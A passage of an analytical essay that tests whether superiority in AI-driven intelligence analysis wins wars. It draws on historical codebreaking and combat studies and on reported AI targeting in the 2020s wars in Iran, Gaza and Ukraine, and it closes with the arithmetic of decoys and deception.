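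Historians also disagree about how well Freyberg used the intelligence he had. Antony Beevor argues that he misread a decoded message and kept troops facing the beaches to meet a large seaborne landing that was never coming. Freyberg's son, Paul, argued that London had forbidden his father to act on Ultra alone, because a sudden move to Maleme might have revealed to the Germans that Britain was reading their messages. More analysts might have corrected the misreading, but they could not have lifted the restriction on using Ultra.

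The intelligence warning probably increased Germany's losses in its victory on Crete. Those losses shocked Hitler so much that he never ordered another large airborne assault. The defenders had fewer soldiers killed than the Germans, and the intelligence deserves some of the credit, but they still lost the island.

### The Atlantic with and without the codes

Midway and Crete were each over in days, so a single accident could have decided them. The Battle of the Atlantic lasted for years, so historians can compare periods when the British could read the U-boats' messages with periods when they could not.

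German submarines, or U-boats, spread out in lines across the convoy routes, and whichever one sighted a convoy radioed headquarters, which called in the others. From June 1941 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read these messages regularly, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the waiting submarines. On 1 February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Atlantic U-boats' Enigma cipher machines, which multiplied the number of starting positions by 26. After that, the British could read almost none of the Atlantic U-boat messages for about ten months. They broke the cipher again in December 1942, using documents that sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat.

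The sinkings and submarine numbers in the table come from Stephen Roskill's official history, *The War at Sea*. The average number of operational U-boats is based on his quarterly figures. The sinkings are worldwide and include a few by Italian and Japanese submarines.

| Half-year | Operational U-boats | Ships sunk by submarines | Ships per U-boat | Could Britain read the messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
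| Jan–June 1941 | 38 | 263 | 7.0 | Regularly only from June |
| July–Dec 1941 | 79 | 169 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Jan–June 1942 | 118 | 585 | 4.9 | Not from February |
| July–Dec 1942 | 186 | 575 | 3.1 | Not until mid-December |
| Jan–June 1943 | 225 | 334 | 1.5 | Mostly |

At first sight, U-boat sinkings suggest that codebreaking helped the Allies, since each U-boat sank more ships when its messages were secure. If the loss of the codes explains the whole difference between the second halves of 1941 and 1942, the Allies lost about 180 more ships in the later period because of it. The German historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated that Ultra had saved about 300 ships in the second half of 1941.

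Other things changed at the same time, however, including some large ones. The United States had just entered the war, and U-boats found easy targets off its east coast, where ships sailed alone until the Americans began organising coastal convoys in the spring of 1942. Reading the U-boats' messages would have helped less there, because there were few convoys to steer around them. The rate per U-boat then fell by more than a third between the first and second halves of 1942, although the British could not read the U-boats' messages for nearly all of both. German codebreakers were also reading an Allied convoy cipher during much of this period, so Britain lacked Ultra while Germany had its own version of it. Escorts had begun to accompany convoys all the way across the ocean by the summer of 1941, which could also explain the drop that summer.

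The Battle of the Atlantic turned in May 1943, when the Allies sank about 40 U-boats and the German navy withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes. Codebreaking helped the Allies send escorts and aircraft where they could do the most harm. But they had been reading U-boat messages for most of the time since December, and they still lost more than 100 ships to submarines in March. By May they also had more long-range aircraft over the middle of the ocean, small aircraft carriers sailing with convoys, extra groups of escorts, and radar that U-boats couldn't detect. The natural experiment is evidence that intelligence reduced what each U-boat could sink, perhaps by a third or more, but it can't precisely separate that effect from the effects of these other changes.

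### Hinsley, Keegan and Kahn

The best-known estimate of Ultra's value comes from F. H. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the writing of the official history of British wartime intelligence. In a 1993 lecture at Cambridge he said that Ultra had shortened the war by "not less than two years" and probably by four. He reasoned that without it the Allies would have lost more ships in the Atlantic and sunk fewer of the ships supplying the German army in North Africa. Egypt might have fallen, and the fighting in Africa would at least have lasted longer. The invasion of France would then have slipped from 1944 to about 1946, and it would have been riskier without decoded messages to confirm that Germany had believed the Allies' deceptions.

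Each step is plausible, and Hinsley knew the material better than almost anyone. But the estimate assumes that nothing else would have ended the war sooner. The Red Army was fighting most of the German army with only occasional help from Ultra, and might have reached Berlin before a delayed invasion had begun. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, so a war in Europe that lasted into 1947 would have been nuclear. "Two years" is therefore better read as an estimate of how much codebreaking sped up the British and American campaigns than of when Germany would have surrendered.

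By Hinsley's account, codebreaking saved a vast number of lives but did not change which side won. It was therefore not decisive in the sense that Krishnan's claim requires.

The British military historian John Keegan thought that admirers of codebreaking gave it too much credit. His *Intelligence in War* (2003) examines cases from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet to the hunt for German rockets, including Midway, Crete and the Atlantic. Keegan argued that fighting decides wars, and that knowing an enemy's plans does not protect a defender who lacks the force and the will to stop them. Crete is his best example. He stressed the role of chance at Midway and treated intelligence as one factor among several in the Atlantic.

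Keegan is right that knowledge alone doesn't win battles, but few people have claimed that it does. Hinsley argues that intelligence makes a given force more effective, and it enters the combat equations in the same way, as a multiplier. Multiplying a very small force still leaves a small one, which is roughly what happened with air defence on Crete. Keegan's cases don't show that the multiplier is small. He also chose them himself, and if he picked famous successes in order to deflate them, his sample would tend to understate the effect of intelligence.

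David Kahn, the American historian of codebreaking, saw the lack of a proper theory of intelligence as a serious gap. In *İstihbaratın Tarihsel Teorisi* (2002), a Turkish translation of his essay *An Historical Theory of Intelligence*, he proposed that intelligence makes the best use of a force's resources, that it is secondary to the force itself, and that it is essential to defence but not to attack. An attacker can succeed while knowing rather little, because the defender has to respond to the attacker's choice of time and place.

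The square law shows how large this difference can be. Suppose 100 defending units must protect four towns against 100 equally good attackers. Without intelligence, the defender puts 25 in each town, and the attacker sends all 100 units against one town, destroys the 25 there, and has about 97 left. If the defender learns which town is the target and puts all 100 there, the battle is a draw. The attacker's advantage came from being free to choose the target and required no intelligence about the defender. Once the defender has identified the town, further analysis of that question adds nothing.

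Crete fits the part of Kahn's theory about attack, because the Germans misjudged the garrison's size by a factor of eight and won anyway. Midway and the Atlantic fit the part about defence. The theory looks weaker for weapons that hit targets hundreds of kilometres away, since the attacker has to know where the targets are. Most of the AI targeting work behind Krishnan's claim involves such weapons. Kahn's distinction still matters for an arms race, because if he is right, a country that builds up its analysis mainly makes itself harder to attack.

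### Surprise across hundreds of battles

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, compared the results of past engagements with his combat model's predictions and treated surprise as one cause of the difference. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), he multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise. In his model, surprise also reduced casualties for the force that achieved it, raised the victim's, and sped up the advance. The effect lasted three days and fell by a third each day. The table's figures rest on the assumption that this means a third of the original bonus.

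| Day | Multiplier after complete surprise | Multiplier after minor surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Complete surprise adds only about 8% to combat power when averaged over a month of fighting. This average understates the value of surprise if the attacker uses the first three days to take a bridge or surround an army, because those gains last after the surprise wears off. The Germans achieved complete surprise in the Ardennes in December 1944 and captured thousands of Americans, but the Allies halted the advance in about ten days.

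Dupuy called surprise the greatest of all combat multipliers, but his figures for its effect deserve less confidence than their decimal places suggest. He set them by judgement and never tested them against his own data, although the Dupuy Institute says its president, Chris Lawrence, later ran substantial tests on larger databases. Dupuy derived the values from what his model failed to explain, so they may include the effects of anything else that went with surprise, such as better planning or a careless opponent. Surprise is also only partly a measure of intelligence, because it can happen when one side's analysts fail or when the other side keeps its secrets well.

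In *On the production of victory* (2003), the economists Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt used regression to estimate how troop numbers, leadership, morale and surprise affected success in battles fought between 1600 and 1973. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, contrary to other writers' emphasis on technology. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter as weapons improved.

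An older comparison by Dupuy's research group seems to contradict them. According to the Dupuy Institute, it found that force ratios were poor predictors of success in two collections of battles. The two results may be compatible, because commanders rarely attack at bad odds unless they have some other advantage, so the smaller attacking forces in the records tend to be the better ones. A simple count of who won therefore hides the value of having more troops, but a regression that allows for leadership and morale can recover some of it. The same bias may hide part of the value of intelligence, if generals who know little about the enemy bring extra troops to be safe.

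The quality of such data limits what any regression can find. The largest collection Dupuy's group made for the US Army, in 1983, covers 600 land battles from the same period, 1600 to 1973, and the Dupuy Institute describes the ratings of factors that affected the outcomes as judgements. Rotte and Schmidt also studied only battles fought before precision weapons became common, and they measured success in battles, not wars.

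### Fighting 73 Easting again

On 26 February 1991, three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard, near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles and destroyed 113 Iraqi ones. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one American. The regiment's tanks had *thermal sights*, which detect heat and can see through blowing sand, while the Iraqi gunners could barely see. Many people took this and similar battles as proof that whoever sees further will win with few losses.

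Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, doubted this. The US Marines in the Gulf War mostly drove older tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with the latest equipment almost always lost to a practice enemy that simulated Soviet-made tanks but knew exactly how to use them. The Iraqis at 73 Easting made serious mistakes. They piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which made their positions visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop shells. Their lookouts sent no warning, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the shooting began, and some mistook it for an air raid and ran to the shelters.

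Researchers had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle in a computer simulation, which let them change one thing and run it again. Biddle reran the simulation with the Iraqi mistakes corrected or American advantages removed.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in 1991 | All | 2 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
| Poor positions | All | About 2 |
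| Neither | All | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | All, but with a straggling formation | More than 25 |

The runs show how much the Iraqis gained from one piece of intelligence, the warning that the Americans were coming. Iraqis in poor positions gained nothing from it, because the Americans could find and hit them with thermal sights whether they were ready or not. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 23 more vehicles when the Iraqis were warned. If the Iraqis had dug in properly, the warning increased American losses by about 45 vehicles, even with thermal sights. The value of the same warning therefore ranged from nothing to two thirds of the attacking force. Freyberg was in a similar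 position on Crete, where he had the warning but lacked much of what he needed to use it.

The American information advantage also depended on how the enemy fought. Biddle's well-prepared Iraqis waited below ground level until they could see a target, so the Americans had nothing to shoot at from long range and had to come close. He concluded that advanced technology makes mistakes far more damaging than before, so it widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between two skilled ones. On that view, a large lead in AI analysis should help most against an army that leaves itself exposed, and a military that cut training to get it would lose more than it gained.

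Other analysts of the war disagreed about the cause. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) answers Daryl Press, who thought that either American skill or American technology would have been enough, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who credited better situational awareness. Biddle agreed that seeing the battlefield accurately matters, but regarded it as something that skilled people achieve with the right equipment. He complained that Mahnken and Watts had not said what evidence could prove their explanation wrong. He also acknowledged that his simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans would have, apart from the mistakes he put in, so the run with no mistakes describes American-quality crews in Iraqi tanks. Correcting just two faults in the real Iraqi army might have done much less than the simulation suggests.

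A later reconstruction gives another reason for caution. Daniels and Petty (2012), in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, built parts of the battle in a different simulation and kept getting far more American losses than occurred. They came close to the historical result only after cutting the accuracy of Iraqi tank guns to a tenth of its starting value and that of the guns on lighter Iraqi vehicles to a quarter. They attributed these cuts to poor Iraqi training. But they had also limited both American thermal sights and Iraqi eyesight to 1,000 metres because of the sandstorm, whereas Biddle credits the sights with an advantage of more than 1,600 metres. If a simulation removes most of the difference in what the two sides can see, it will need some other reason for the Iraqis to miss.

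Neither version of the battle includes observation from the air. Biddle's careful defenders survive because a tank gunner can't see into a hole in the ground, but the small drones now common over Ukraine often can.

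## AI analysts in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The wars of the 2020s are the first in which armies have used AI on a large scale to sort intelligence and propose targets. They offer direct evidence on how much a big increase in analysis raises the number of strikes and whether more strikes bring a war closer to a settlement.

### The slowest step in the kill chain

A force attacking a target has to find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, get approval, fire and check the result. Soldiers call this sequence the *kill chain*. Every target goes through every step, so in the long run a force can't strike more targets than its slowest step can handle.

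Suppose a force can find 200 targets a day, approve 40 and strike 100, so it makes 40 strikes a day. If AI makes approval fifty times faster, the staff could approve 2,000 targets a day, but the force would still find only 200 and be able to strike only 100. Strikes would rise only 2.5 times, from 40 to 100 a day, and even faster approval would not increase them further.

This count ignores differences in the value of the targets. If 100 of the 200 targets matter three times as much as the other 100, a staff that picks the best 100 does 1.5 times as much damage as one that picks 100 at random. So even when weapons are the limit, more analysis can help until the staff reliably picks the best 100.

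Faster analysis also helps against moving targets, but other delays may matter more. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Cutting the rest of the process from 90 seconds to 12, the range of Krishnan's fastest timings, would shorten the whole sequence by a fifth with a five-minute wait and by 2% with an hour's wait.

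### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in images automatically, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it. According to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the system puts satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship positions and classified reports on one screen and picks out possible targets. The Pentagon has since added language models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly.

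A Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Steckler reports that, according to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official, Maven's computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

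In a similar comparison in 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figures are only roughly comparable, because one comes from exercises and the other from a real war, but a hundredfold saving in staff is too large for that difference alone to explain.

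AI has also taken over work outside targeting. During the war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, seated data scientists beside its operations staff. Vincent reports that they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours of work. The command's AI chief gave much of the credit to the seating plan, because specialists who had worked in another building could now see problems as they arose.

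Some officials doubt that this amounts to analysis. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had proved useful, but that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). By analysis he meant judgement, such as working out what an enemy intends, and he accepted that AI speeds up research. Heuer similarly distinguished finding or counting things from predicting what a leader will do.

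### Iran: thousands of targets and no settlement

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The US military struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days.

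That is an average of 342 a day, or about 7% of capacity if the staff could process 5,000 targets a day. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, and 5,000 is probably a peak. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the speed of analysis did not limit the number of strikes, at least after the first few days. The limit could have been aircraft, munitions, or the number of targets worth hitting.

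After praising Maven's part in the campaign, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether American logistics could support that kind of fighting for months or years, Harper reports. He mentioned preparing for a 180-day fight, which at the same pace would mean about 62,000 strikes. The Navy's budgets for 2024 and 2025 paid for only a few dozen new Tomahawk cruise missiles a year. Aircraft can use cheaper bombs for many of the strikes once they can fly safely overhead, but defence against ballistic missiles depends on scarce interceptors. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, American crews fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of the stock by press estimates.

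Another official, James Mazol, who helps to run the Pentagon's research, did describe compute as "one of our biggest challenges", according to Harper. The Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it wants Congress to fund secure centres of its own and computers in containers near the fighting. This supports Krishnan's view that computing is scarce for armed forces. But the shortage Mazol describes arises because the military can't use much of America's huge stock of chips for secret work, so national totals are a poor measure of how much analysis it can do.

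The campaign has achieved much less politically than its strike count would suggest. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials, and in June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to end the war (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). On 10 July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, although talks continued (The Straits Times, 2026). By early December the talks had stalled, and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. American ships were blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

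Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News coverage reposted in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no need for military action "at this stage" because the blockade and economic pressure were doing serious damage, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Nine months into the war, Washington was relying mainly on a blockade, a method navies used long before computers.

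Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but has not led to strategic success, and he compares the strike totals to bomb counts in the Vietnam War. The United States had most of the world's AI computing power and Iran had very little, so if a lead in analysis were enough to settle a war, it should have settled this one easily.

Supporters of the claim can fairly reply that the United States fought a limited war, mostly from the air and sea, and that nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without AI. But because the war was limited, the result depended on what American leaders were prepared to do and what Iranian leaders were prepared to accept, and more AI analysts would not have changed either very much.

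### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. According to Just Security, by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own public entrances and a sports field painted on the ground. American target data still listed the building as military.

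An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Blame for the strike is still in dispute, partly because the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Lawmakers said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the inquiry, reported that investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026)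 summarises that reporting, but its headline goes further than the findings. Some staff apparently expected Maven to detect that the intelligence was out of date, and it didn't. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The company later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target.

Others blame people for the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed warnings to check old target data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's practices and lists earlier mistaken strikes made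 without this kind of AI.

These accounts are compatible, because an old record, a missing link between two systems and a rushed review could each have been necessary for the mistake. The review was thin. Bloomberg reported that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team looked at the Minab site. With 1,000 targets to check in a twelve-hour shift, one person would have had 43 seconds for each.

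AI analysts could have prevented the strike with little computing power. At an hour per target, about 42 of them could have compared all 1,000 targets with recent satellite pictures in a day. A thousand copies reading only the old database would have repeated its mistake. The New York Times also reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which suggests that too few people were keeping naval targets up to date. AI could relieve that shortage too. Minab is therefore a good argument for using AI to check targets, but the checks don't need much computing power. The military needed up-to-date pictures, connected databases and commanders who insisted on a check.

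### Gaza: when checking becomes the limit

Israel had already found that software could produce targets faster than its forces attacked them. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the fighting of May 2021, an AI system produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked about half of them.

Israel used such systems much more widely after Hamas's surprise attack of 7 October 2023, which got past one of the most closely watched borders in the world. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong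 about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined every target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the system had probably listed about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Careful checking would have been the slowest step, so the military seems to have checked less carefully. Under the kill chain formula, this is an improvement, because the formula measures only how many targets get through.

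In two years of war, Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 Palestinians killed. The October 2025 ceasefire left Israeli troops holding about half of the territory and Hamas in control of most of the rest. Hamas returned its remaining living hostages under the deal but still had its weapons when the United States announced the second stage of the ceasefire plan in January 2026.

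Israel had overwhelming superiority in intelligence and firepower throughout the war in Gaza, and it weakened Hamas badly. But its declared aim was to end Hamas's rule, which required another authority to take over. Israel and its allies had not agreed on one, and finding more targets could not produce one.

### Ukraine: both sides have AI

In Gaza and Iran, one side had nearly all the AI. Russia and Ukraine both use AI, and neither has broken through. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, which was still its largest annual gain since 2022. Steckler reported in August 2026 that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day.

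AI has made those drones much more effective. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need to launch 133 drones instead of 667 to get 100 to their targets, which is equivalent to a fivefold increase in production. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. This is some of the best evidence that AI gives an army more combat power, but the computing happens on a small chip inside the drone, so it is weak evidence that a country with more data centres fights better.

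These drones still need people. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. A representative of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

Communication links are another limit. Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio signals between pilots and drones, and many units now steer drones through long fibre-optic cables instead. In an Atlantic Council article, *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, Kaluderovic (2026) argues that jamming will also determine how useful large computers are. She imagines a Ukrainian attack with 800 autonomous drones that depend on Western data centres, in which Russian jammers cut the connection after eighteen minutes. The drones continue with their old instructions,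 although the Russian guns have already moved.

The battle is invented, but her bandwidth figures show why she expects the problem. One high-definition drone video needs about 10 megabits a second, and a Starlink satellite terminal can send 10 to 30, enough for one to three videos. If a computer at the front analyzes the video and sends only a short report on each target, say 1,000 bytes, the same link can carry at least 1,250 reports a second. Moving some of the analysis forward could make better use of a weak link than any amount of extra computing at the receiving end.

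Kaluderovic proposes computing in layers. Data centres abroad would train models and study long-term patterns. Protected centres inside Ukraine would handle work that can't wait for a distant connection. Rugged servers would coordinate drones for brigades and battalions, and each drone would carry enough computing to finish its task alone. Some Ukrainian interceptor drones already work this way in their last seconds of flight. They lock on to a Russian drone by sight and switch off their radio, so the enemy has no radio link to jam.

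She estimates that a battalion's server would cost about $5 million, including protection, power and cooling. At $1,000 each, the same money would buy 5,000 more drones, or ten for each of the 500 the server could coordinate at a time. The server looks like a bad buy for a single attack, but it can be reused. Over a hundred attacks with 500 new drones each, it would add only $100 to the cost of each drone.

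She also counts about 58 data centres in Ukraine and 251 in Russia, but Ukraine can use the West's much more advanced cloud services. Which side has more computing depends on whether those services are included, and Ukraine can use them only while its links to them work. "Victory will not hinge on who possesses the most servers in aggregate," she writes. Ukraine is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign computing. Defence Matters reports that the head of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile network, said the military is the country's biggest user of AI.

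Communication links and skilled pilots have been the main limits on drone attacks, but they don't fully explain why the front moves so slowly. Both armies can also see almost anything that moves near the front, so neither can safely gather the troops and vehicles needed for a breakthrough.

### Why organisations absorb AI slowly

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. His main example is autonomous drones. He expects software alone to be easier to build and spread, but still to face technical limits, inertia and integration problems. He discusses computing power mainly as a technical problem, and mostly in terms of the small computers that drones can carry. The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on such hardware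 than in the laboratory.

His most useful example comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006 an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, kept changing how they worked together and, by its commander's account, raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make this pairing standard, using an ageing drone called the Shadow. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, so some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, partly because officers had little reason to report that it wasn't working. The Army had therefore tested the pairing successfully years before it could use it widely.

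The same reluctance applies to software. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure how it would behave in combat. He may well have been right. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon now requires its offices to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that in May 2026 it increased the number of approved suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to test models. They worry that operators will stop trusting models whose faults nobody has identified, and will work around them. If that happens, a great deal of the analysis the Pentagon pays for would go unused.

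Jensen and Strohmeyer want American military staffs to be smaller and to work with AI agents. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they argue that American headquarters still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow and too vulnerable to Chinese attacks on the networks that connect them. They compared three designs for the smaller staffs, called Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judged the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. They expect smaller staffs to produce better options faster. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI.

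Jensen and Strohmeyer also want more computing power, better-protected networks and officers who can take over if the AI fails. Taking over would be hard for a small staff. If 20 people using Maven do the work of 2,000, the same 20 could do only about 1% of it without Maven. A small headquarters is easier to hide and move, but it has far fewer people to do the work when an enemy cuts its links. An army could keep extra trained officers in reserve, but it would then save fewer staff.

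### When the constraint moves

Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that binding constraints change. The table shows what happens if the force in the earlier example, after AI has sped up approval, increases its capacity to find targets, to strike them, or both.

| Change | Targets it can find a day | Targets it can approve | Targets it can strike | Strikes made |
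|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Five times the finding | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Five times the weapons | 200 | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Both | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

Finding five times as many targets adds no strikes while weapons are scarce, but it adds 300 strikes a day once the force has plenty of weapons. Evidence from Iran that extra analysis would have added little could therefore become outdated if the United States built enough weapons.

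Cheap weapons could arrive fairly quickly. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 to make an attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later, according to Steckler. Fully autonomous drones would also need fewer pilots and depend less on radio links, the two main constraints in Ukraine. An army with thousands of drones to launch each day would have more use for analysts to tell it where to send them.

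Progress has been uneven, though. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most of the barriers, because leaders would accept risks that they refuse in peacetime. But he warns that it might then be too late, because the United States still lacks the factories and the substitutes for Chinese components that mass production would need. Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones. If the value of analysis depends on having enough weapons to act on it, a country with fewer chips and more factories could get more out of each AI analyst.

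Removing human approval would shift the constraint faster, but it is more dangerous. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force making 100 strikes a day hits one wrong target a day, and a force making 500 hits five. People can catch some of these errors, but only if they have time to look. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not amount to control when AI leaves so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon is working on agents that would offer commanders new targets "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). But in the Iran war, the staff could already process far more targets than the military struck, so a shortage of options may not be the problem to solve.

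## How deception reduces the value of more analysis

An enemy who expects AI analysts to be looking for him can tamper with the evidence they depend on without touching a computer. If he does it well, adding analysts may only make the other side more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Hiding, decoys and false stories

An enemy can hide his forces under nets or in tunnels, or keep radio silence, so that analysts get too little evidence. He can put out false targets, such as inflatable tanks or drones without warheads, so that they get too much. He can also plant clues that all fit a plan he doesn't intend to carry out.

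*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, distinguishes deception that leaves a commander unsure from deception that makes him confident of something false. Russia tries to cause confusion almost every night by sending dozens of decoy drones to swamp Ukraine's air defences. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine tried to plant a false belief. Its drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of robotic ground vehicles then attacked where the Russians didn't expect them and took a section of trench.

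### The price of a decoy

Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers and 300 decoys, and a sensor flags 90% of the launchers and 10% of the decoys. It would flag 90 launchers and 30 decoys, so a flagged object is 75% likely to be a launcher. If the enemy puts out 900 decoys instead, the sensor would flag 90 of them, and the likelihood falls to 50%.

| Decoys | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Chance that a flagged object is real |
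|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2,700 | 90 | 270 | 25% |

If every missile destroys what it is aimed at and the sensor works equally well in each case, an attacker with 90 missiles would destroy 90 launchers when there are no decoys, about 68 when there are 300 decoys, and 45 when there are 900.

To get back to a 75% chance against 900 decoys, the attacker needs a signal that launchers produce 27 times as often as decoys do, which means flagging about 3 in every 100 decoys instead of 10. Whether a sensor that good is worth buying depends on prices. If a decoy costs $20,000 and a missile $1 million, the extra 600 decoys cost the enemy $12 million. With the original sensor, every ten decoys waste one missile on average, so those 600 waste $60 million worth of missiles. The attacker should be willing to pay up to $60 million for the better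 sensor. But the enemy could then add another 1,800 decoys for $36 million and bring the chance back down to 50%.

These prices are invented, but decoys can be cheap in practice. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them.

AI analysts help if the data contain a difference between decoys and real weapons that nobody has noticed. For example, a heat image might show that a wooden launcher has no warm engine, and a better model might spot this. But if the image is too blurred to distinguish wood from steel, adding more analysts won't help. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data can't increase the information they carry about whatever produced them.

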